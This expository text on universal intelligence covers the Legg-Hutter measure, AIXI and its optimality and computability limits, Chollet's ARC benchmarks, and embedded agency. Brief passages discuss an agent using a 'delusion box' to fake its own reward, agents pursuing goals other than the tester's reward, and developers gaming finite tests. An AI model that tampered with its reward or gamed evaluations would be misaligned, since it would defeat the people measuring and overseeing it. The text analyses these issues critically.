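| Environments | a set the designer chooses | all computable ones with capped rewards |
| Weight | p(E), from the designer | 2^(−K(μ)), from simplicity |
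| Score | utility of the state history | expected total reward |

Legg and Hutter replace the designer's p(E) with weights that favor simpler environments, and the designer's U with the sum of the rewards each environment gives. A floor-cleaning world that rewards clean squares and one that rewards dirty squares are therefore separate environments, and both count toward the agent's score.

The reward is part of the percept, but it can still depend on things the agent can't see. The program that describes the environment tracks the whole state, so it can reward a robot for a clean floor in the next room. Because the program can also base rewards on the entire history, the limits on what Markov rewards can express don't apply here.

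In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter also write the measure as the value of a single game. Before the game starts, someone draws an environment at random, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and doesn't tell the agent which one it is. (If the weights sum to less than 1, the remaining probability goes to a game with no reward.) The agent's expected reward in this game is Υ(π). So universal intelligence is still expected performance in the textbook's sense, but in one task environment that contains all the others. Hutter's AIXI is the perfectly rational agent for that task environment and has the highest possible score.

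### A specialist and a learner

To see how strongly the weights favour simple environments, consider an invented comparison. A specialist scores a perfect 1 in one environment of complexity 20 and 0 everywhere else. A learner scores only 0.3 in one environment of complexity 3 and 0 everywhere else. Their universal intelligence is:

- specialist: 1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095
- learner: 0.3 × 2⁻³ = 0.0375

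The learner's score is about 39,000 times higher. To match it, the specialist would have to master more than 39,000 environments of complexity 20.

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to illustrate why a narrow expert isn't generally intelligent. Deep Blue would score very highly in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight in their measure, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. If the rules of chess changed slightly, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but engineers would have to reprogram Deep Blue.

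But the weights penalise complex tasks as well as narrow skills. An agent that learned medicine, law and engineering from scratch would add very little to its score by practising them, because their environments take long programs to describe. Most of its score would have to come from tiny artificial worlds. Legg and Hutter expect an agent that can learn such professions to do well in those worlds too. That seems likely if the agent really learns, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

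### How Legg and Hutter rank some simple agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue that it puts some simple agents in a sensible order:

| Agent | How it chooses | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | picks every action with equal probability | all regularities |
| Deep Blue | plays chess | everything except chess |
| Basic learner | picks the action that has earned most after the current observation | patterns that involve earlier actions |
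| Learner with more memory | does the same using the last two actions, observations and rewards | benefits that come later |
| Planner | maximises the sum of the next two rewards | longer plans |

Each of the three learning agents also acts at random 10% of the time, so it keeps trying alternatives. Each ranks higher than the learning agent listed before it in the table. The basic learner ranks above the random agent and Deep Blue because almost any environment has some structure it can use.

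Legg and Hutter describe an environment that separates the basic learner from the one with more memory. It rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one, and the observation is always blank. The best policy is to alternate between the two actions. This requires choosing each action based on the last one, which an agent can do if it remembers its recent actions but not if it uses only the current observation.

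The playground slide shows what the planner adds. In each cycle at the bottom, the agent can rest or climb. Resting in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴, while climbing earns nothing. From the top the agent always slides down in the next cycle, whatever it does, and if that is cycle k it earns 2⁻ᵏ. Counting from the first action, always resting earns

1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + … = 1/16,

while climbing at every opportunity earns

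0 + 1/4 + 0 + 1/16 + … = 1/3.

An agent that maximises only its next reward mostly rests, because resting always gives a higher immediate reward than climbing. It occasionally climbs the slide when it acts at random. If it already knows the rewards, it climbs 5% of the time and scores about 0.08. The planner compares resting for two cycles with climbing and then sliding, and mostly climbs. It scores about 0.32, slightly less than 1/3 because it also acts at random.

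These figures leave out the time spent learning the rules, which matters a lot when rewards halve every cycle. After ten cycles, less than 0.1% of the original total is left. The learner with more memory also has a larger table to fill, so it may learn more slowly than the basic learner in environments where the current observation is enough. Legg and Hutter write that it does better "in general", but they don't calculate either score, and they acknowledge that more complex agents are difficult to compare.

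Legg and Hutter don't place humans in the ranking. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments could settle the question.

### Approximating something nobody can compute

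Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that prints a given string, we would need to know that no shorter program prints it. Some shorter programs may still be running, and no general method can determine which will stop. A search can find tighter upper bounds on the string's complexity, but we can't tell when it has reached the true value.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are proposing a definition, not a practical test. They compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity that would allow significant compression. Nobody can fully verify that a sequence meets this definition, so in practice people check for many particular regularities. If those checks were the definition, someone could construct a sequence that passed them all despite having an obvious pattern.

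A tester could generate random programs, run the agent in the environments they describe and average its rewards. If the generator picks each program by tossing a coin for every bit, short programs already come up more often, so also weighting the results by simplicity would count it twice. The tester could instead go through the programs from shortest to longest, but would then have to reset the agent each time so that it can't learn the order. Legg and Joel Veness later built a test that uses random sampling, running agents on programs in a very small programming language.

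The tester also needs a computable substitute for K. One candidate is Leonid Levin's *Kt complexity*, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, has a complexity of 40. Kt also excludes short programs that run practically forever, which few people would call simple.

José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in his *C-Test*, which looks like part of an IQ test. One question, with a complexity of 9, is to find the next letter after a, d, g, j (the answer is m). A harder one, with a complexity of 12, is to continue a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g). People who took the test got reasonable results. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the C-Test only measures prediction, whereas succeeding in the world also requires acting. A developer could game a test that uses a finite sample of short environments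 by tuning an agent to the kinds of program that the generator tends to produce.

### Agents that want something else

Universal intelligence measures only how much reward an agent collects. A brilliant agent that ignored the reward signal and pursued its own goal would score well only by accident. An agent that understood every environment perfectly and always chose the least rewarding action would have the lowest score, below the random agent.

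Legg and Hutter accept that an agent without any objective could be intelligent in an abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This answers the case of an agent with no goal, but not that of an agent with a goal other than the tester's reward, whose intelligence might be easy to observe. For example, a chess player's indifference to money doesn't make them worse at chess. For such an agent, a low score shows only that the tester couldn't motivate it. The measure is much better suited to systems that a developer has trained to respond to rewards than to finished programs with a fixed purpose.

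The reward also has to stay outside the agent's control, since an agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own inputs, could fake the reward. Legg and Hutter write that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. They include this system in the environment to keep the formula simple.

Other critics object that the measure depends only on behaviour, so a gigantic lookup table could score as well as a machine that worked out its answers. Legg and Hutter accept this, because a table that solved a huge range of problems would have the ability they want to measure. They likewise say that understanding and consciousness count only if they affect performance on some problem.

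They also leave out computing time and memory, unlike bounded optimality, which starts with a fixed machine. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Efficiency still matters to them as an engineering goal. This argument is about computational efficiency, which is different from how much experience an agent needs before it performs well.

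### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Roughly, a system gets more credit for a skill that required difficult generalisation, and less if it started with a lot of relevant knowledge or needed a lot of practice.

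Universal intelligence already reflects learning speed, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way and scores lower than a fast learner. But the formula doesn't adjust for what the agent knew at the start. Suppose one agent has a built-in rule to alternate between two actions, and another discovers the rule after a few cycles. In an environment that rewards alternating, the first agent scores higher, even though by Chollet's standard it has shown no intelligence there, because it hasn't acquired a skill.

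Legg and Hutter come close to Chollet's view themselves. They ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and write that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". But an agent that succeeds immediately still gets full credit under their formula. A partial defence is that built-in answers help only in environments the designer foresaw, and no finite program can contain answers for every environment. Even so, prior knowledge of the few simple environments that carry most weight can raise an agent's score a good deal.

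Chollet also created the ARC tests. The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are visual grid puzzles in which the system has to work out an unfamiliar rule. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it, much like an agent in one of Legg and Hutter's environments. The games assume only basic knowledge, and humans can solve all of them, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

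AI systems have now reached top scores on both recent versions. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. On ARC-AGI-3, the result depends heavily on the software around the model. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, while a "provider adapter" also preserves its earlier reasoning:

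| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard setup, 81.2%. OpenAI had found that settings also affect the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests. A universal intelligence score would likewise depend on both the model and its surrounding code.

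ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is direct evidence that the model learns efficiently within a game. It doesn't show how the model compares with people under Chollet's definition, which also takes prior knowledge and experience into account, because the model had far more training than any person before the game began.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 one. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, its agents try a few actions at a time and write confirmed and rejected rules to files. The system doesn't train on the test games, but it starts with a language model of 176 billion parameters. Faisal mentions a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the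 public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The larger system has more skill, but to compare their intelligence in Chollet's sense, we would also need to measure each one's prior knowledge and experience, which the scores don't include.

Practical tests need replacing once systems master them. ARC Prize is already developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks intended to require inventing new ideas. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't need replacing in this way because it already includes every computable task, but that also makes it impossible to administer as a test.

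### Using the measure to describe superintelligence

Legg and Hutter are among the authors of a recent report that uses their measure in a looser way. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, discuss how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They treat intelligence as a continuum, with the "Legg-Hutter score" as its scale, and describe three points on it:

- **Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks.
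- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI)** outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks of human interest.
- **Universal AI** is the theoretical maximum, AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues think of a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. It should also be perhaps ten times faster. They chose an early date because better tools make people more capable, and with no fixed date the experts could in principle build a superintelligence and let it do the work. Systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go, don't qualify. A single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

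Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score "is not literal", and they don't estimate it for a person, a current model or a group of experts. They conclude from it that intelligence has no natural stopping point at the human level but does have a definite upper limit. They also warn that the score covers an agent's whole life of learning. For a fair comparison, a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has received the same training data, rather than one that hasn't seen anything yet.

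The universal intelligence scale doesn't exactly match the definitions of AGI and ASI. Those definitions are based on human tasks, which have long descriptions and therefore tiny weights on the scale. If a system goes from 0 to a perfect 1 in a thousand environments of complexity 100 and improves nowhere else, its universal intelligence rises by about 8 × 10⁻²⁸, whereas the learner that scored 0.3 in one trivial environment had 0.0375. A real superintelligence would probably do better in simple environments too, but the definition of ASI requires only that it outperform experts.

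Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that "all computable tasks" may be too broad, and suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding the rest would invalidate many of the theorems about AIXI. A softer version would keep every environment but give more weight to the ones that matter to people. Someone would then have to decide which environments matter, much as the designer chooses p(E) in Russell and Subramanian's formula.

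## Which agent is optimal when the environment is unknown?

Suppose an agent can go left or right at each step. Going left always gives a reward of 0.6. Going right always gives 1 in one possible environment and 0 in another, and the agent gives each environment a probability of 1/2. If it has only one step, it should go left, because going right gives an expected reward of 0.5.

With two steps, the agent does better by going right first. If that pays 1, it goes right again and gets 2 in total. If that pays 0, it switches to left and gets 0.6 in total. The average is (2 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3, compared with 1.2 for going left twice. Going right first is better only because the agent can choose its second action after seeing the first reward. If it had to fix both actions in advance, the best plan would be to go left twice.

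So an agent that maximises expected reward explores without a separate rule that tells it to, but only if exploring looks worthwhile under its prior. With n steps and a probability p that going right pays 1, going right first is better if

p > 0.6/(0.4n + 0.6).

The threshold is about 43% for 2 steps, 13% for 10 and 1.5% for 100. An agent with 100 steps and p = 1% is below the threshold, so it goes left every time. If going right gives a reward of 1, the agent misses 40 points without ever finding out.

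### AIXI's equation

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does the same calculation with every computable environment as a hypothesis:

1. Give each environment ν a prior weight w(ν), with more weight for environments that have short programs.
2. Combine them into a single *mixture* environment, ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, which gives each percept sequence its average probability for a given series of actions.
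3. Choose the agent function with the highest expected reward in ξ.

AIXI is therefore the perfectly rational agent for the environment ξ. It needs no separate learning step because ξ already includes learning. In the example, ξ is an environment in which the first move to the right gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and every later move to the right gives the same reward as the first.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. Split into two for readability, the action in cycle k is

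aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W,

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over all programs q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| k, m | the current cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
| aᵢ | the action in cycle i |
| oᵢ, rᵢ | the observation and reward in cycle i, which together form the percept |
| U | the reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program |
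| q | a program that takes the agent's actions and returns percepts |
| ℓ(q) | the length of q in bits |
| W | the total weight of the programs that produce this exact series of percepts |
| max, Σ | choose the best action, then add up over the possible percepts |

The agent chooses aₖ by working backwards from the last cycle. For each possible complete history, it multiplies the remaining reward by W. It sums the results over the possible last percepts and picks the last action that makes this sum largest, then repeats the summing and choosing for each earlier cycle, back to aₖ. Maximising and summing alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action.

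The past actions and percepts in the formula are the ones that actually occurred, so any program that would have produced different percepts drops out. Random environments need no separate treatment, since each one is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic programs. (Strictly, W should be divided by the weight of all programs that fit the history so far. That number is the same for every action, so leaving it out doesn't change the choice.)

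A designer still has to choose m and U. Discounting can replace the fixed lifetime m, but nothing replaces U, and a difference of a few bits in program length can change what the agent should do. Suppose that on some machine U, the program in which going right gives a reward of 0 is three bits shorter than the one in which it gives 1. If these are the only two hypotheses, p is 1/9 instead of 1/2, and going right is worthwhile only if the agent has more than 12 steps, instead of at least two.

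### What AIXI learns and what it doesn't

The mixture comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, now known as *Solomonoff induction*. If a predictor that is given the source of the data makes E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E errors plus a term of order √E. The choice of reference machine matters little in the long run. Any universal machine can run another's programs with a fixed translation program of c bits, so switching machines changes the weights by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. Enough data outweighs any fixed factor.

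AIXI achieves only part of this. As it acts, its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong. An agent that always goes left never learns what reward it would get by going right, unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it doesn't. Hutter had proved a weaker result: if a single policy can, in every environment of a class, earn as much in the long run as an agent that knows the environment from the start, then a variant of AIXI can too. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet this condition. In one environment, going left at the start leads to "heaven"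 (a reward of 1 forever) and right leads to "hell" (a reward of 0 forever). In another, the outcomes are swapped, so no policy does well in both.

### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how badly AIXI can behave when the choice of reference machine is unlucky or malicious. Their *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "do nothing".

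1. Define an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but sends it to hell the first time it does anything else.
2. Give this environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is still a universal prior.
3. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same percepts. Their relative weights never change, and the probability that disobedience leads to hell stays at 1/(1 + ε).
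4. Disobeying is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
5. So whenever ξ predicts that following π will earn more than ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one.

With ε = 0.1, AIXI assigns a 91% probability that deviating from the policy π leads to hell, so deviating has an expected value of at most 0.09. If π is "always go left" and going left keeps giving a reward of 0.6, AIXI goes left forever and never takes the single harmless step to the right that would refute the threat.

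The result holds only for computable policies, and AIXI may abandon the policy once its expected future reward falls to ε or below. The threat also works only if the agent's hypotheses include environments where mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it can see the state of every environment it considers, can always recover from mistakes, and plans further and further ahead. Without such restrictions, AIXI can fail even at simple tasks. For example, when the reward is 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

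Their *indifference prior* works only for a finite lifetime of m steps. The reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as a secret key and uses each bit to decide whether to swap the agent's two actions at that step. All keys have equal weight, so the agent's expected reward is the same whatever it does. In the one-step version of the opening example, left and right would both be worth (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. Every policy is optimal under this prior, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

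### Pareto optimality and intelligence rankings

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Pareto optimality can be a useful test when there are few environments. In the two environments of the opening example, going left and then right scores 1.6 and 0.6. This policy fails the test because going right first and then adapting scores 2 and 0.6.

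Leike and Hutter prove, however, that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so the criterion excludes none. Take a robot that never moves and a rival that does better in some environment. The two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is to stay still and 0 forever if it moves. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't match or beat the motionless robot everywhere. The same argument applies to any policy and any rival that does better somewhere.

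AIXI also has the highest possible universal intelligence, but only if the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent. Leike and Hutter derive three results for a discounted version of the measure:

- For any measure, there is an AIXI with a different universal prior whose score is as close as you like to the lowest possible.
- For any AIXI, there is a measure that gives it almost 0 and some other agents almost 1. It puts a weight of, say, 0.999 on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven.
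- For any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a measure on which it scores almost as high as any agent can.

Changing the machine can also reverse ordinary rankings. The previous section compared a learner that scored 0.3 in an environment of complexity 3 with a specialist that scored 1 in an environment of complexity 20. On a machine where the specialist's environment takes a 3-bit program and the learner's takes 20 bits, the specialist's weighted score is 0.125 and the learner's is about 0.0000003.

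Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" because it depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Their constructions are deliberately perverse, and don't show that switching between two sensible machines would greatly change the scores of, for example, a random agent and a good learner. But Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that didn't depend on anyone's choices, and their formula alone doesn't provide one.

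### Is there a natural reference machine?

One proposal for ruling out strange machines is to accept only those that can translate to and from some standard machine with short programs. This would exclude the indifference prior, because its machine needs m extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. It works less well against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and the translation in the other direction is also fairly short if π is as simple as "do nothing". The proposal also still requires someone to choose the standard machine.

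In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by averaging over machines. He considered universal machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter translations more likely, and looked for a stable distribution over them, but none exists. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies predictors that assign weights to all universal machines and update those weights on a set of example sequences. Young proves that this produces exactly the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. Averaging over machines therefore doesn't remove the choice, because somebody has to choose the weights.

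Other defenders accept the dependence and argue that it is harmless. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that a designer can make any sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it. This is a good answer for prediction, but it works for an agent only if the added knowledge covers the actions the agent would otherwise avoid. AIXI doesn't have universal convergence, and *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that a defender who gives that up is left with language dependence and subjectivity.

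*Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the dependence as useful, because a designer can reduce the training the agent needs by putting prior knowledge into the machine. On this view, a dogmatic AIXI isn't irrational. An agent that is 91% sure that opening a door leads to permanent disaster should leave it shut. This seems to me a sound defence of AIXI's reasoning, but it gives up the idea of an agent that is optimal whatever its prior.

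### Forcing the agent to explore

Another remedy is to make a Bayesian agent explore more than its prior recommends, as Tor Lattimore's *BayesExp* does. The gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero for any choice of reference machine.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a simpler method:

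1. Draw one environment at random, using the agent's current probabilities.
2. Act optimally for that environment until nearly all of the discounted future has passed.
3. Update the probabilities and draw again.

The expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value provably goes to zero in every environment in the class, but the proof gives no rate of convergence.

In the opening example with an endless life and a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent never goes right if p is below about 13%. Suppose p is 1%. About once in every hundred draws, the Thompson sampler draws the environment in which going right pays 1. It then goes right, and that single move shows it which environment it is in. The chance that it still hasn't gone right after 500 draws is less than 1%.

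Exploring is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Leike and Hutter note that an agent can satisfy BayesExp's optimality criterion by walking into a trap, because the criterion compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, and in a trap even the best policy may earn very little reward. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues can bound the total loss from Thompson sampling only by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

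A limited period of forced exploration may not help either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* argues that an agent with a good prior will explore sensibly anyway, while a bad prior may include environments that cause disaster only later. For example, if the prior includes an environment where only disobedience after step 1,000 leads to hell, experimenting during the first 1,000 steps can't rule that environment out.

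If we judge an agent by its expected reward from the start, the result depends on the prior. The prior matters much less if we judge the agent by what it does in the limit, but this criterion allows the agent to do any amount of damage along the way.

### An optimal agent without a model of the environment

AIXI predicts what the environment will do and then plans. Much of practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, which means that the agent learns directly how good its actions are. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments. They call it AIQI, and it works like this:

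1. Record the total discounted reward that followed past actions, over a fixed number of steps and rounded down to a grid.
2. Combine many possible predictors of these totals into a Bayesian mixture, as AIXI does with environments.
3. Predict the total for each available action.
4. Usually take the action with the highest prediction, but act at random with a small probability τ.

A total is known only after the rewards have arrived, so AIQI adds the totals to its history at regular intervals instead of at every step.

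For any tolerance, Kim and Lee show how to set AIQI's parameters so that, with probability 1, its value eventually stays within that tolerance of the best possible value. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, AIQI can meet this standard by acting at random once in 1,000 steps, rounding down to the nearest 0.001, adding up rewards over 66 steps and recording a total every 104 steps. The random actions are necessary because no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can meet the standard for every tolerance below 1/4.

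The proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the mixture must contain the correct predictor of AIQI's rewards. This condition is circular because those rewards depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it.

The guarantee also doesn't protect AIQI from traps. Suppose one of its four actions is always fatal. With τ = 0.001, AIQI takes that action by accident with probability 0.00025 per step, so it has about a 92% chance of doing so within 10,000 steps. After that, no policy can earn any reward, so the gap is zero and AIQI counts as optimal.

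AIXI and AIQI differ when they learn from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a door leads to a room with a valuable button, and the agents learn from records of a robot that often entered the room but rarely pressed the button. AIQI learns that entering is usually followed by a low reward, so it may stay out. AIXI can learn what the button does from the few presses, and plan to go in and press it. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this kind of situation even when some policy succeeds, whereas AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can.

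AIQI doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem about recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices, which covers only agents that accept many different goals, because AIQI has only one goal.

### Replacing reward with a general utility

AIXI maximises a sum of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter extend it to a utility function over whole interaction histories and ask when an optimal policy exists. Sometimes none does. Suppose an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. The agent can always do better by pressing one step later, so no policy is optimal.

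Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button's utility function is not continuous. Waiting a million steps and then pressing is worth almost 1, but waiting forever is worth 0, even though the two histories are identical for the first million steps. Discounting restores continuity. For example, if a reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, it is best to press at step 2.

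Continuity guarantees an optimal policy for the following reason:

1. Take a series of policies whose values approach the highest possible value.
2. There are finitely many actions and percepts, so infinitely many of these policies make the same choices at the first step. Of those, infinitely many make the same choices at the second step, and so on.
3. The choices picked out in this way form a complete policy.
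4. Policies in the series agree with it for longer and longer, so by continuity their values approach its value, which must therefore be the highest possible.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimal policy to exist. For example, the utility that is 1 if a robot visits square A infinitely often and 0 otherwise isn't continuous, but if the robot can always get to A, it is optimal to keep returning to A.

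Using a general utility function also requires deciding how to interpret hypotheses that stop predicting. AIXI's mixture has to include programs that return a few percepts and then compute forever without returning another, because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Wyeth and Hutter consider both the interpretation mentioned earlier, that the agent dies, and a second one, that the hypothesis doesn't predict what happens next.

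The best action can depend on which of the two readings is used. In the earlier example, Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but may end the interaction first. If ending means death, action 1 is better, with a value of 1 against 2/3. If ending means ignorance, the missing rewards could be anything from 1 to 2 per step. Always taking action 2 then has a value between 4/3 and 2, so it is better whatever the missing rewards are.

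For the second reading, Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation. Here it gives 4/3. They don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. For ordinary rewards that are never negative and can be 0, the cautious rule gives the same values as the death reading, because the worst continuation gives zero reward.

If an interaction can end in death, even adding a constant to every reward can change which action is best. Subtracting 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment makes them −2 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Under the death reading, action 1 is then worth −2 and action 2 −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2, which might kill it. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards.

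### How close can a program get to AIXI?

No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, but a program might approximate them. A function is *limit computable* if some program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the correct one, even if nobody can tell how close the current answer is. In 2012, Hutter described AIXI as limit computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the original version with an infinite lifetime is not limit computable, at least for some reference machines.

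One obstacle is that a program can't always tell whether two actions are equally good. Suppose going left is worth exactly 0.6, and the program's estimates for going right are 0.59, 0.599, 0.5999 and so on. Either action is fine if the values are equal, but no finite number of estimates shows whether going right is slightly better. The other obstacle is that the original definition of value assumes that the interaction never ends, and a program can't verify this.

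Leike and Hutter remove the first obstacle by accepting any action within ε of the best, and the second by defining value recursively, one step at a time. The resulting agent is limit computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp with the same long-run guarantee. For the general utilities of Wyeth and Hutter, a program can approximate the cautious value from below if it can also approximate the utility function and the environment from below. Under the death reading, this isn't always possible when rewards can be negative.

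In principle, an ordinary program can score almost as well as AIXI. Discounting makes later rewards count for little, so a finite lookup table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps is enough if k is large enough. Some program contains this table, but nobody knows how to find that program.

Hutter's computable version, *AIXItl*, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, but still needs far too much computation to be practical. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

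A more practical approximation, *MC-AIXI-CTW*, replaces the set of all programs with a method from data compression and samples possible futures instead of searching them all. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues point out that with brute-force approximations of AIXI, the computation needed for each equal gain in universal intelligence grows very rapidly.

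## What fails when the agent is part of its environment?

The vacuum cleaner, the chess program and AIXI all interact with their environments only through percepts and actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents *dualistic* and compare them to someone playing a video game, who sees the game on a screen and affects it only through a controller. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning it is made of the same material as the rest of the world.

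Each of the earlier definitions relies on this separation. The agent function f stays the same for the agent's whole life, so nothing in the environment can rewrite a row of the table. The environment's next state depends on the latest action but not on f, so the environment can't react to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read its actions and return percepts. All of this hides several facts about real agents:

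- Other people or accidents can change an agent's code and memory, or destroy them.
- A manufacturer can run the same program on a thousand robots.
- Anyone with a copy of the program can run it to predict what the agent will do.
- The agent is smaller than the world it has to model.

A robot with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible memory states. A world consisting of this memory and one light switch has twice as many, so the robot can't have a different memory state for every state of the world.

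A short program might still describe that world exactly. The robot could store the laws of physics and the starting conditions but lack the time to work out what follows from them. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow for it, because if the robot doesn't know what a hypothesis predicts, it can't tell whether an observation counts for or against that hypothesis.

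### No hypothesis contains AIXI

AIXI considers every computable environment, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game, neither can represent the other exactly, and the theorem that their predictions converge to the truth no longer applies.

AIXI might still perform well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that even if all its hypotheses are false, its total prediction error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount. But its beliefs may then oscillate forever, and the existing optimality results for its actions all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

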